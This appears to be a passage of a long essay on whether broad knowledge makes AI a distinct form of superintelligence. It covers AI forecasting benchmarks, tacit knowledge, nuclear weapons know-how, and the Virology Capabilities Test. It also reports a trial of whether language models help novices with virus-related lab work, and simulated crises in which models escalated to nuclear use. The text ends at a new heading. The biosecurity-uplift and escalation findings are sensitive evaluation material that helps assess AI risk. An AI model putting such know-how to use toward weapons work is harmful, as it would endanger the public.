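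Tetlock's experts did hardly any better in their own field than experts from other fields did, and simple statistical rules beat both. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), added that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein didn't blame the experts, because they thought such events were too complex for anyone to forecast.

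Tetlock's result supports breadth of knowledge less than it seems to, because he sorted people by how they thought, not by how many subjects they knew. Someone who knows only one country well is a fox if she considers several explanations for what happens there. A model that can answer questions in 285 fields could still behave like a hedgehog if it adopts the first explanation that the question's wording suggests.

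Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, a contest whose best entrants became known as *superforecasters*. They outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, despite having no particular expertise in most of the questions. One of their main techniques was to list the things that could make an event happen or not, then judge how much each mattered. Broad knowledge should make such lists longer, but the superforecasters built theirs mostly through research and effort.

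### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster loses more. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

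If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second part is zero when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating. The first part remains even for a perfect forecaster. A Brier score of 0.1 could therefore come from excellent forecasts of uncertain events or poor forecasts of nearly certain ones, so forecasters are easy to compare only when they answer the same questions.

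### Models against crowds and superforecasters

In early 2024, language models were clearly behind the crowds on forecasting websites. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, describes a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowds (lower is better).

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of each system's score comes from *market questions*, such as who will win an election, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The other half comes from *dataset questions*, such as whether a share price will rise, which a program generates from statistics. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still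 ahead, scoring 0.081 (lower is better) against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Market questions are more relevant to judgement, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up numbers and working out base rates.

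The company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing this, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all come from 2024, while the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that because several systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. The institute itself says that its comparison gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

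The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best ten bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did.

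| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the next score as −0.26, which is also too close to zero to show which team was better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The professionals had some advantages in the spring, including three days for each question and the chance to discuss it with each other, whereas the bots had 90 minutes.

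On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants made forecasts on topics such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

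The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals, because its human entrants may not be the world's best and luck strongly affects the result of a single tournament. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random errors beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. Together, the 2026 results show the best systems roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but not yet clearly ahead.

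### Breadth, or fast reading?

Besides recalling what they know, these systems search the news, reason at length, average many forecasts and adjust the result, and most also look at what other people have predicted. Any of these steps, rather than breadth of knowledge, could explain their accuracy.

Search seems to improve forecasts a great deal. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions. In a live test on 64 prediction markets, it scored about 0.10 (lower is better). Without its search tool it scored about 0.36, which is worse than saying 50% every time. A model whose knowledge stops months before the question can be confidently wrong about who is still in office. Metaculus found a smaller difference when it ran DeepSeek-R1 with various search tools and with none.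 The model did better with Metaculus's usual news search than with no research, but the margins of error overlapped.

The systems also benefit a lot from the forecasts of human crowds. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four AI systems with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule copies the market price for market questions and uses the base rate for each type of dataset question. The table uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

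| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price and base rates, no model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (first of two dates only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B (second date only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |

Only Murphy's system beat the rule overall by a statistically significant margin, and even that margin wasn't significant on market questions alone. All four systems could see the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a company preprint from June 2026, goes further and claims that two years of larger models have not changed this. Alur and colleagues found that their system did worse than market prices, but that combining the two did better than prices alone. So a model can add some information to the market price, though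 probably much less than its raw score suggests. Murphy's comparison dates from April 2026, so it leaves out newer systems and any later versions of these four.

Averaging helps for a purely mathematical reason. If several runs of a model give different probabilities for one event, then

average score of the runs = score of their average + variance of the runs.

If three runs give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. Their average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging never gives a larger squared error than the runs have on average, and it helps most when the runs disagree. This holds for any forecasters, however little they know.

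But adding weak forecasters to a team helps only up to a point. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12 in the summer tournament.

Language models also tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues say that a model may give 0.6 when the true chance is 0.85. Its expected score by the formula above is 0.1275 + 0.0625 = 0.19, whereas a forecast of 0.85 would have an expected score of 0.1275. A common remedy is to raise the odds to some power. With a power of two, a forecast of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1). This adjusts the model's calibration without adding any knowledge. It doesn't always help, and Murphy found no clear overall gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

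More reasoning also helps. Metaculus ran eight models, each in two versions, and the version that reasoned more did better all eight times. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen once in 256 tries. Both versions of a model presumably have the same facts in their weights, so breadth can't easily explain the difference.

Models that differ in knowledge but not in reasoning ability are harder to find. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come fairly close. On Haas and colleagues' test of obscure facts, o3 got 52% right and o4-mini 23%. Metaculus gave both models the same prompt and news search and scored them against its other bots. o3 scored 8.5 and o4-mini 6.6, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Murphy's results are similar. With a basic search set-up, Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, scored 70.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.2. When the models also had to keep organised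 notes on the evidence, Pro scored about one point higher than Flash.

Stored facts therefore seem to add little once a model can search, at least on questions like these. That fits the experience a forecaster describes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from his work with the forecasting firm Preseen. He thinks models generally have worse judgement than people but can do a week of his research in half an hour, so they can base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel.

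Breadth still helps somewhat in these examples. A model that couldn't read Amharic, or didn't know that the Vatican publishes newsletters, couldn't have used those sources, however fast it read. But o4-mini also has broad knowledge, despite its gaps, so the comparisons suggest that making an already broad model broader adds little. They don't show how well a forecaster with the same reasoning ability but only one specialty would do, because nobody has built one.

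### From forecasts to strategy

Someone making a decision usually needs a *conditional* forecast, such as how likely a hospital ward is to reopen on time if the hospital hires a second contractor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts the blogger spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

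Even a good conditional forecast may not show which choice is better. Hospitals that evacuate after a fire probably lose more patients than those that don't, because they had worse fires. A forecaster could correctly predict more deaths if a hospital evacuates, but the administrator would be wrong to conclude that evacuation kills patients. She needs a *causal* forecast, which compares what would happen to the same hospital under each choice. Such forecasts are hard to score because she can only make one choice and never sees the outcome of the other.

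Anil Doshi and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), asked language models and people which of several business models was better. Single judgements by a language model were often inconsistent or biased, but averages over many language models and prompts resembled experts' views. This is useful if the alternative is to pay for a panel of experts. Agreement with experts doesn't show that the language models were right, since nobody launched the businesses and the experts might be poor judges.

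A field experiment in Kenya came closer to real decisions. Nicholas Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gave small-business owners an adviser built on GPT-4 and followed their results. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The model could presumably advise on marketing, accounting and hiring, but the owners had to choose which advice to follow. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the average result could well be different today.

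Researchers have also tested models' strategic judgement in simulated crises, where the stakes are higher. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes a similar exercise with newer models. The models reasoned in a sophisticated way about deterrence and their opponents' intentions, but at least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly all of the games.

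*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on the model and on how it was instructed. When the models acted out a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

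These exercises give little evidence of how well a model would advise a real government, because the players risk nothing and nobody knows which response would have turned out best. They do suggest that models tend to escalate conflicts, a weakness that broad knowledge won't fix. Rivera and colleagues wondered whether this happens because scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. If so, a model that learned from the whole literature would also absorb this emphasis.

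There is a more general reason to expect strategy to lag behind forecasting. Kahneman and Klein argued that people develop good intuitions only where the same cues keep predicting the same outcomes and where practice brings fast, clear feedback. Forecasting questions supply the feedback. Developers can also give a model a snapshot of past news, score its forecasts, change its instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with a person who remembers the answers. But wars and mergers are rare, each differs from the last, and learning whether a decision was good can take years.

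Some organisations already use AI forecasting systems. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic forecasts regulation for a large American company and has worked for the British government. It is unclear whether these organisations' decisions have improved.

### Ceilings on prediction

More knowledge and better reasoning may eventually stop improving forecasts. Jeffrey Heninger argues this for the research group AI Impacts, using the example of *chaotic* systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is a thousand times more precise than the forecaster needs, the forecast is useful for about ten days, because 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. Making the measurement another thousand times more precise adds only about ten more days. No measurement is perfect, and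 chaos can amplify even atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects large objects. When that happens, nobody can predict the details beyond a certain time, however intelligent they are.

Weather forecasters seem fairly close to this limit. Heninger says simulations become useless after about 10 days, and Hindustan Times says weather becomes random after about 15. Human affairs may be partly chaotic too. Heninger thinks chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would also make people harder to manipulate. Kahneman and Klein ask what would have happened to the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, something nobody could have forecast from the politics of the time.

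However, chaos rules out fewer forecasts than one might expect. A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a date next year can still say that January will be colder than July on average, and averages stay predictable in many chaotic systems. People can also adjust as they go. A good pinball player doesn't know where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but she can keep hitting it away from the drain.

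*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also replies that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are near it. Superforecasters are evidence for this. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, so most people were well below the limit on those questions. Nobody knows how much better than superforecasters it is possible to be, and AI systems have only just matched them, so their results can't yet show how much.

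A small improvement in accuracy can also be worth a lot if a forecaster can use it many times. Suppose someone places 1,000 independent bets at even odds and each time stakes the share of her money that maximises long-run growth. If she is right 52% of the time, she should stake 4%, and her money typically grows about 2.2-fold. If she is right 55% of the time, she should stake 10%, and it typically grows about 150-fold.

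One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but this could be luck. At fair prices, the chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000 is at most 1 in 55,000, so a million people gambling this way could produce up to 18 such winners by chance. Preseen's third place in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup makes skill more likely. FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 on Kalshi between June and September, which is perhaps a more typical return.

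The calculation assumes that the bets are independent, that other traders don't copy them and that no single loss is ruinous. Many business decisions, such as which invoices to chase or how much stock to order, roughly meet these conditions. But a government may have to decide only once whether to blockade a port, so being right 55% of the time instead of 52% would hardly change its prospects.

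## What does knowledge learned from text leave out?

A model that has read every published account of a hospital fire could still misjudge when the ward will reopen, because some of the relevant facts are not in writing. Text can lack knowledge for at least three reasons: people may be unable to put it into words, they may never have taken the time to write it down, or it may change so often that any written account soon becomes wrong.

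### Unsayable, unrecorded and local knowledge

The nurse who can tell at a glance that a patient is about to get worse can't explain how she does it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, said of such cases that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side they are falling to, but few know they do it, and telling a learner the rule won't keep her from falling off.

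Other knowledge would be easy to put into words. Suppose the hospital's maintenance man knows that the sprinkler valve feels fully open half a turn before it really is. He could explain it in one sentence, but nobody has asked him, and he assumes everyone knows. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this *relational* tacit knowledge, because it stays unsaid only because of how people deal with one another. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what others don't know. Collins distinguishes it from *somatic* tacit knowledge, which is in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle, and *collective* tacit knowledge, which people absorb by living in a society, such as when it is all right to joke with a frightened family.

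In 2001, Collins described how Western laboratories had taken about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how little energy a sapphire crystal loses as it vibrates. The delay was partly because the published papers left out know-how that the Russians could pass on in person. He suggested that scientists could prevent some such delays by adding a little more detail to their reports.

Anyone could write down that the chair is propping open the fire door, but the note would be wrong as soon as somebody moved the chair. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ships are about to sail half empty. A central planner can't collect them all before they change, but Hayek argued that prices let people use such facts without knowing them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use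 less of it without finding out why. This is probably one reason AI forecasting systems gain so much from seeing market prices.

Polanyi was also arguing against planners. According to Dennis, Polanyi thought scientists' know-how was too personal for a state ever to possess, so the state should let scientists run their own affairs.

People often use "tacit knowledge" for both the nurse's kind and the maintenance man's. A definition that Physics Today quotes covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The distinction in brackets matters for a language model because it can learn about the valve once somebody writes the fact down, but it can't learn what the nurse knows that way, since the nurse can't put it into words.

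### Knowledge that dies with its holders

A society could lose expertise that exists only in people, even if its libraries survive. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who later wanted them would partly have to reinvent them, because the old documents would not be enough.

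Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with designers. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected the design work to be simple. As the two sociologists recounted in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Dennis adds that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 such designers.

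The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed.

Both cases are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry as well as a bomb, so we can't tell from the four years it took how much the documents left out. The Livermore designers deliberately tried something very different from the Los Alamos weapons, so written knowledge of the old designs may not have helped them much. And several countries eventually recreated the know-how themselves. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it.

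Equipment can also replace know-how. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. A task that requires tacit skill in one decade may not require it in the next, so it is hard to claim that a given task will always need an experienced person.

Claims about tacit knowledge can also be self-serving. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) accepts that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their disagreements tend to follow their interests. A laboratory that wants to keep its budget, for example, has reason to say that its designers' judgement is irreplaceable. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside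 changes in materials, institutions and the way people talk about the weapons.

### A written test of know-how

The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to test whether language models have this kind of practical knowledge. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, written with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most are about what made an experiment go wrong or how to fix it. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

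Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions of the test they answered, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The newest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

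The experts' score is surprisingly low. The pictures in the test don't seem to explain it, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer model, gives an expert score of 21.1% for the questions without images. One possibility is that each virology expert has practical experience with only a few viruses and methods, and knows little about what goes wrong with the rest. If so, a model that has read thousands of people's accounts of their failed experiments would have the same advantage here as it does on exams in 285 subfields. Another possibility is that experts disagree about the right answers, in which case the test partly measures agreement with the people who wrote it.

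Text-only scores also leave out the questions that require images, which make up 172 of the 279 questions (62%) in the version of the test used for Beam. A virologist often has to judge whether cells look healthy, but the other 107 questions never require this.

### Is the tacit knowledge in text after all?

The models' scores show that much of the know-how people supposedly learn only at the bench is available in text, or that a model can infer it from text. Some of it presumably comes from forum posts, theses and manufacturers' troubleshooting advice. Each contains a few tricks that published papers leave out, and no virologist has time to read them all.

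But virologists can only write questions about what they can put into words. The test therefore covers knowledge like the maintenance man's, but it can't cover how a procedure feels in the hands, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows this.

Text can also reveal knowledge that its writers couldn't have stated. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about the theft of Canadian maple syrup. After nine paragraphs, ChatGPT confidently named him as the author, but it couldn't point to anything specific that had given him away. Lee had never described his style in enough detail for someone to recognise it. The model learned it from his published articles, much as the nurse learned to recognise a failing patient from others she had seen.

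Cunningham argues more generally that if a model can accurately predict people's judgements, its weights must in effect contain the tacit knowledge behind them. He illustrates this with a simple example in which the right answers form a curve. A person can give the curve's height at any point she is shown, but she has only a rough idea of its overall shape, so she gets it wrong when asked where the peak is. A program that has learned to predict her answers can find the peak by checking every point.

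Cunningham gives the example of text summaries. Researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters could recognise a good summary even if they couldn't easily have written one. He admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

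The same method could work for the nurse, but hospitals record measurements such as blood pressure, not nurses' hunches. If the hospital had recorded thousands of her judgements, along with what she could see at the time, a model could learn to predict them, and researchers could work out which signs she was reacting to. So knowledge that nobody can put into words may still be learnable from data.

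### 153 novices in a laboratory

People also have to be able to put a model's know-how into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at the non-profit Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists very small earlier trials, including one with eight participants that found no evidence of a benefit and one with ten that tended to favour the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

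From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks related to producing a harmless virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them who could use leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

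Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. The table compares the share of people who completed it with the share the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and with the predictions of superforecasters and subject experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 of these forecasters and experts beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

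| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture task alone, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. The difference in cell culture just missed statistical significance, though people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

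So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with models somewhat reducing the success rate, not changing it, or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

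The planned comparison is even less informative by itself. If three more people with models had completed the core sequence, the ratio between the groups would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.8. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was more likely than not even if the models were quite useful. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%, so the trial is moderately good evidence against an effect that large.

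The study can't rule out that models help, and it doesn't cover trained scientists. It is also out of date, because participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks.

### Why the exam scores didn't carry over

Still, the results on written tests were very different. Novices with models of the same generation scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' desk-based trial, novices with these models did far better than novices with only the internet.

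One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But cell culture, which supposedly takes a mentor to learn, was much easier than the researchers expected. More than half of the people without models managed it by watching videos and practising. Beginners seem able to acquire at least some tacit knowledge without meeting anyone who has it.

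Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that models were frequently wrong. The errors were often about facts that can be written down, such as which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. SecureBio, which published the reanalysis, has a stake in the question because it also helped build the Virology Capabilities Test. But Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, also told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

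Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how that an experiment needs. The trial shows why this is unhelpful. A better language model may solve the problem if a novice fails because the model named the wrong material, but it will do little for her if she fails because her hands are clumsy.

The novices also had to describe their problems. In the written test, an expert has already picked out the relevant details and put them in technical language. A beginner may not know which details matter, and 40% of the people with access to models never showed one a picture of their work. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, which should help show how much the result changes with better models.

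### How the gaps might close

Since the novices found videos useful, training models on video is an obvious next step. *Ego-EXTRA* (Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues, 2025) recorded trainees through cameras in their glasses while an expert watched from the trainee's viewpoint and told them what to do. The recordings include the conversation, both people's eye movements and the trainee's hand positions. An expert watching somebody about to make a mistake will probably say things she would never have thought to put in a manual. But a video doesn't record how hard to press or what a failing motor smells like.

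Much of the knowledge missing from public text is recorded somewhere private. The maintenance man may have mentioned the valve in an email three years ago. A public model can't have trained on that email, but an agent with access to the hospital's files could find it. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes one such agent, which can pull files from a scientist's email, search electronic laboratory notebooks and write a report. The article cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab. This fits the idea that models have so far been most useful where the knowledge was already in documents.

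Models can also gather new knowledge through experiments. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory ran them. Over six rounds in six months, the project cut the cost of making a certain protein from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. People chose the problem and set the limits. Just before the largest gain, they also improved some of the ingredients and gave GPT-5 internet access, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was due to the model. OpenAI has described a similar project in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory method and revised them based on the results.

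Robots suit experiments that a machine can repeat thousands of times. For the fire door, it would be much cheaper to ask the night staff. Breadth could help here, because a model that has read many reports on fires should know that people prop doors open and that it should ask. It doesn't need to know the local fact if it knows what kind of local fact to look for. The staff may not admit to propping the door open, though, since that could get them into trouble. Their answer may also be out of date if somebody has since moved the chair, so the model will have to keep asking.

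### The growing stock of hunches

Even if developers captured all the know-how that exists today, people would keep producing more. Lee argues that scientists do this constantly. As they run experiments, they form hunches, vague associations and half-finished theories, and only later work out how to state and defend a few of them. He compares what people can state to the tip of an iceberg, and thinks original ideas come from the part below the water.

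A language model also has hunches, as the maple syrup essay showed, but it forms nearly all of them in training because its weights are fixed afterwards. An agent that works on a problem for weeks has to clear its limited working memory from time to time, so it leaves notes in files for the next run. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week and has each one write notes for the next. Each worker can pass on only what she can put into words.

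How far this leaves models behind depends on how fast people turn hunches into something a model can learn from. Suppose the researchers in a field gain *g* units of new know-how a year, and each year they write up a share *w* of whatever they haven't yet written. The unwritten stock stops growing when *w* × stock = *g*, which is when

stock = *g* / *w*.

If people write up a quarter of their unrecorded know-how each year (*w* = 1/4), the stock settles at four years' worth of new know-how. Video, company records and agents that ask questions would raise *w* and shrink the stock, but new hunches would keep it from reaching zero. For know-how that nobody can record, *w* is zero, and the stock grows until people forget it or retire.

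Lee grants that models will make progress on fairly hard problems because they are fast enough to write very detailed notes and go through thousands of rounds of work. But he doubts that this is enough for jobs in which experience builds up over decades. Developers can also get around fixed weights by training the next model on records of what the last one did. The next model could then form hunches about that work, as ChatGPT did about Lee's prose. This would be slower than the learning a scientist does while she works, and it would miss whatever the records left out.

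Lee predicted that people would have to do our deep thinking for at least the next few years. That already looks doubtful in mathematics, where a model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. But mathematics is unusually well suited to a model that learned from text, because a finished proof has to state everything it depends on. A biologist may distrust a result because the cells looked slightly wrong but never write that down, and a model can't learn about her doubt from a paper that doesn't mention it.

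## Is breadth a fourth form of superintelligence?

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are speed, collective and quality. A mind that knew hundreds of fields but worked alone, thought at a human pace and reasoned like an ordinary educated person would not fit any of them. Whether it would be a fourth form depends on whether breadth does anything the other three can't, and partly on what we mean by intelligence.

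### Where earlier lists put memory

Bostrom considered how much a machine could know, but he treated it as an ingredient of superintelligence rather than a form of it. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a passage from his book listing ten advantages of digital minds over brains. Five come from hardware: faster components, faster internal communication, more components, more storage, and greater reliability and lifespan. The other five come from software. Digital minds are easier to edit and copy, the copies can share goals and memories, and designers can add new modules, such as one that makes engineering as effortless as seeing is for us.

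Storage covers two kinds of memory. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room might immediately grasp relationships that we have to work through slowly. For long-term memory, he cites the estimate of about a billion bits per adult. He isn't sure people ever fill their long-term memory, because they take in information so slowly. A billion bits over 70 years is less than half a bit per second.

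Before Bostrom's book, Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorted machine advantages into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve oneself, better co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Breadth is not one of these groups either. The nearest items are larger memory, which Sotala mentions under hardware, and the transfer of skills, which he puts under co-operation. If minds can package a skill as a module, one mind can learn it and pass it to all the others.

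Perhaps breadth is missing from both lists because nobody had yet built a machine that was broad without being especially clever, or because it reduces to the other items.

### Three conditions and four imaginary minds

Breadth should probably meet three conditions to count as a separate form:

1. It can vary while speed, the number of members and quality stay the same.
2. In practice, more of the other three can't make up for a lack of it.
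3. It has effects that the other three don't have.

The test needs the words "in practice" because a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation. Without those words, no form of superintelligence would pass.

Four imaginary minds help to apply the conditions.

| Imaginary mind | Speed | Members | Reasoning | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sped up a thousandfold in a library | 1,000 times human | One | Ordinary | Low at first |
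| A perfectly coordinated university | Human | Thousands | Ordinary | High as a whole, low in each member |
| A system that recalls everything | Human | One | Poor | Very high |
| A superb reasoner who knows nothing | Human | One | Superb | None |

Breadth clearly meets the first condition in a thought experiment, and it comes fairly close in real models. Li tested open models and found that models of a fixed size became much better at reasoning between 2023 and 2026, with no detectable gain in recall of obscure facts.

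### Could a fast enough reader become broad?

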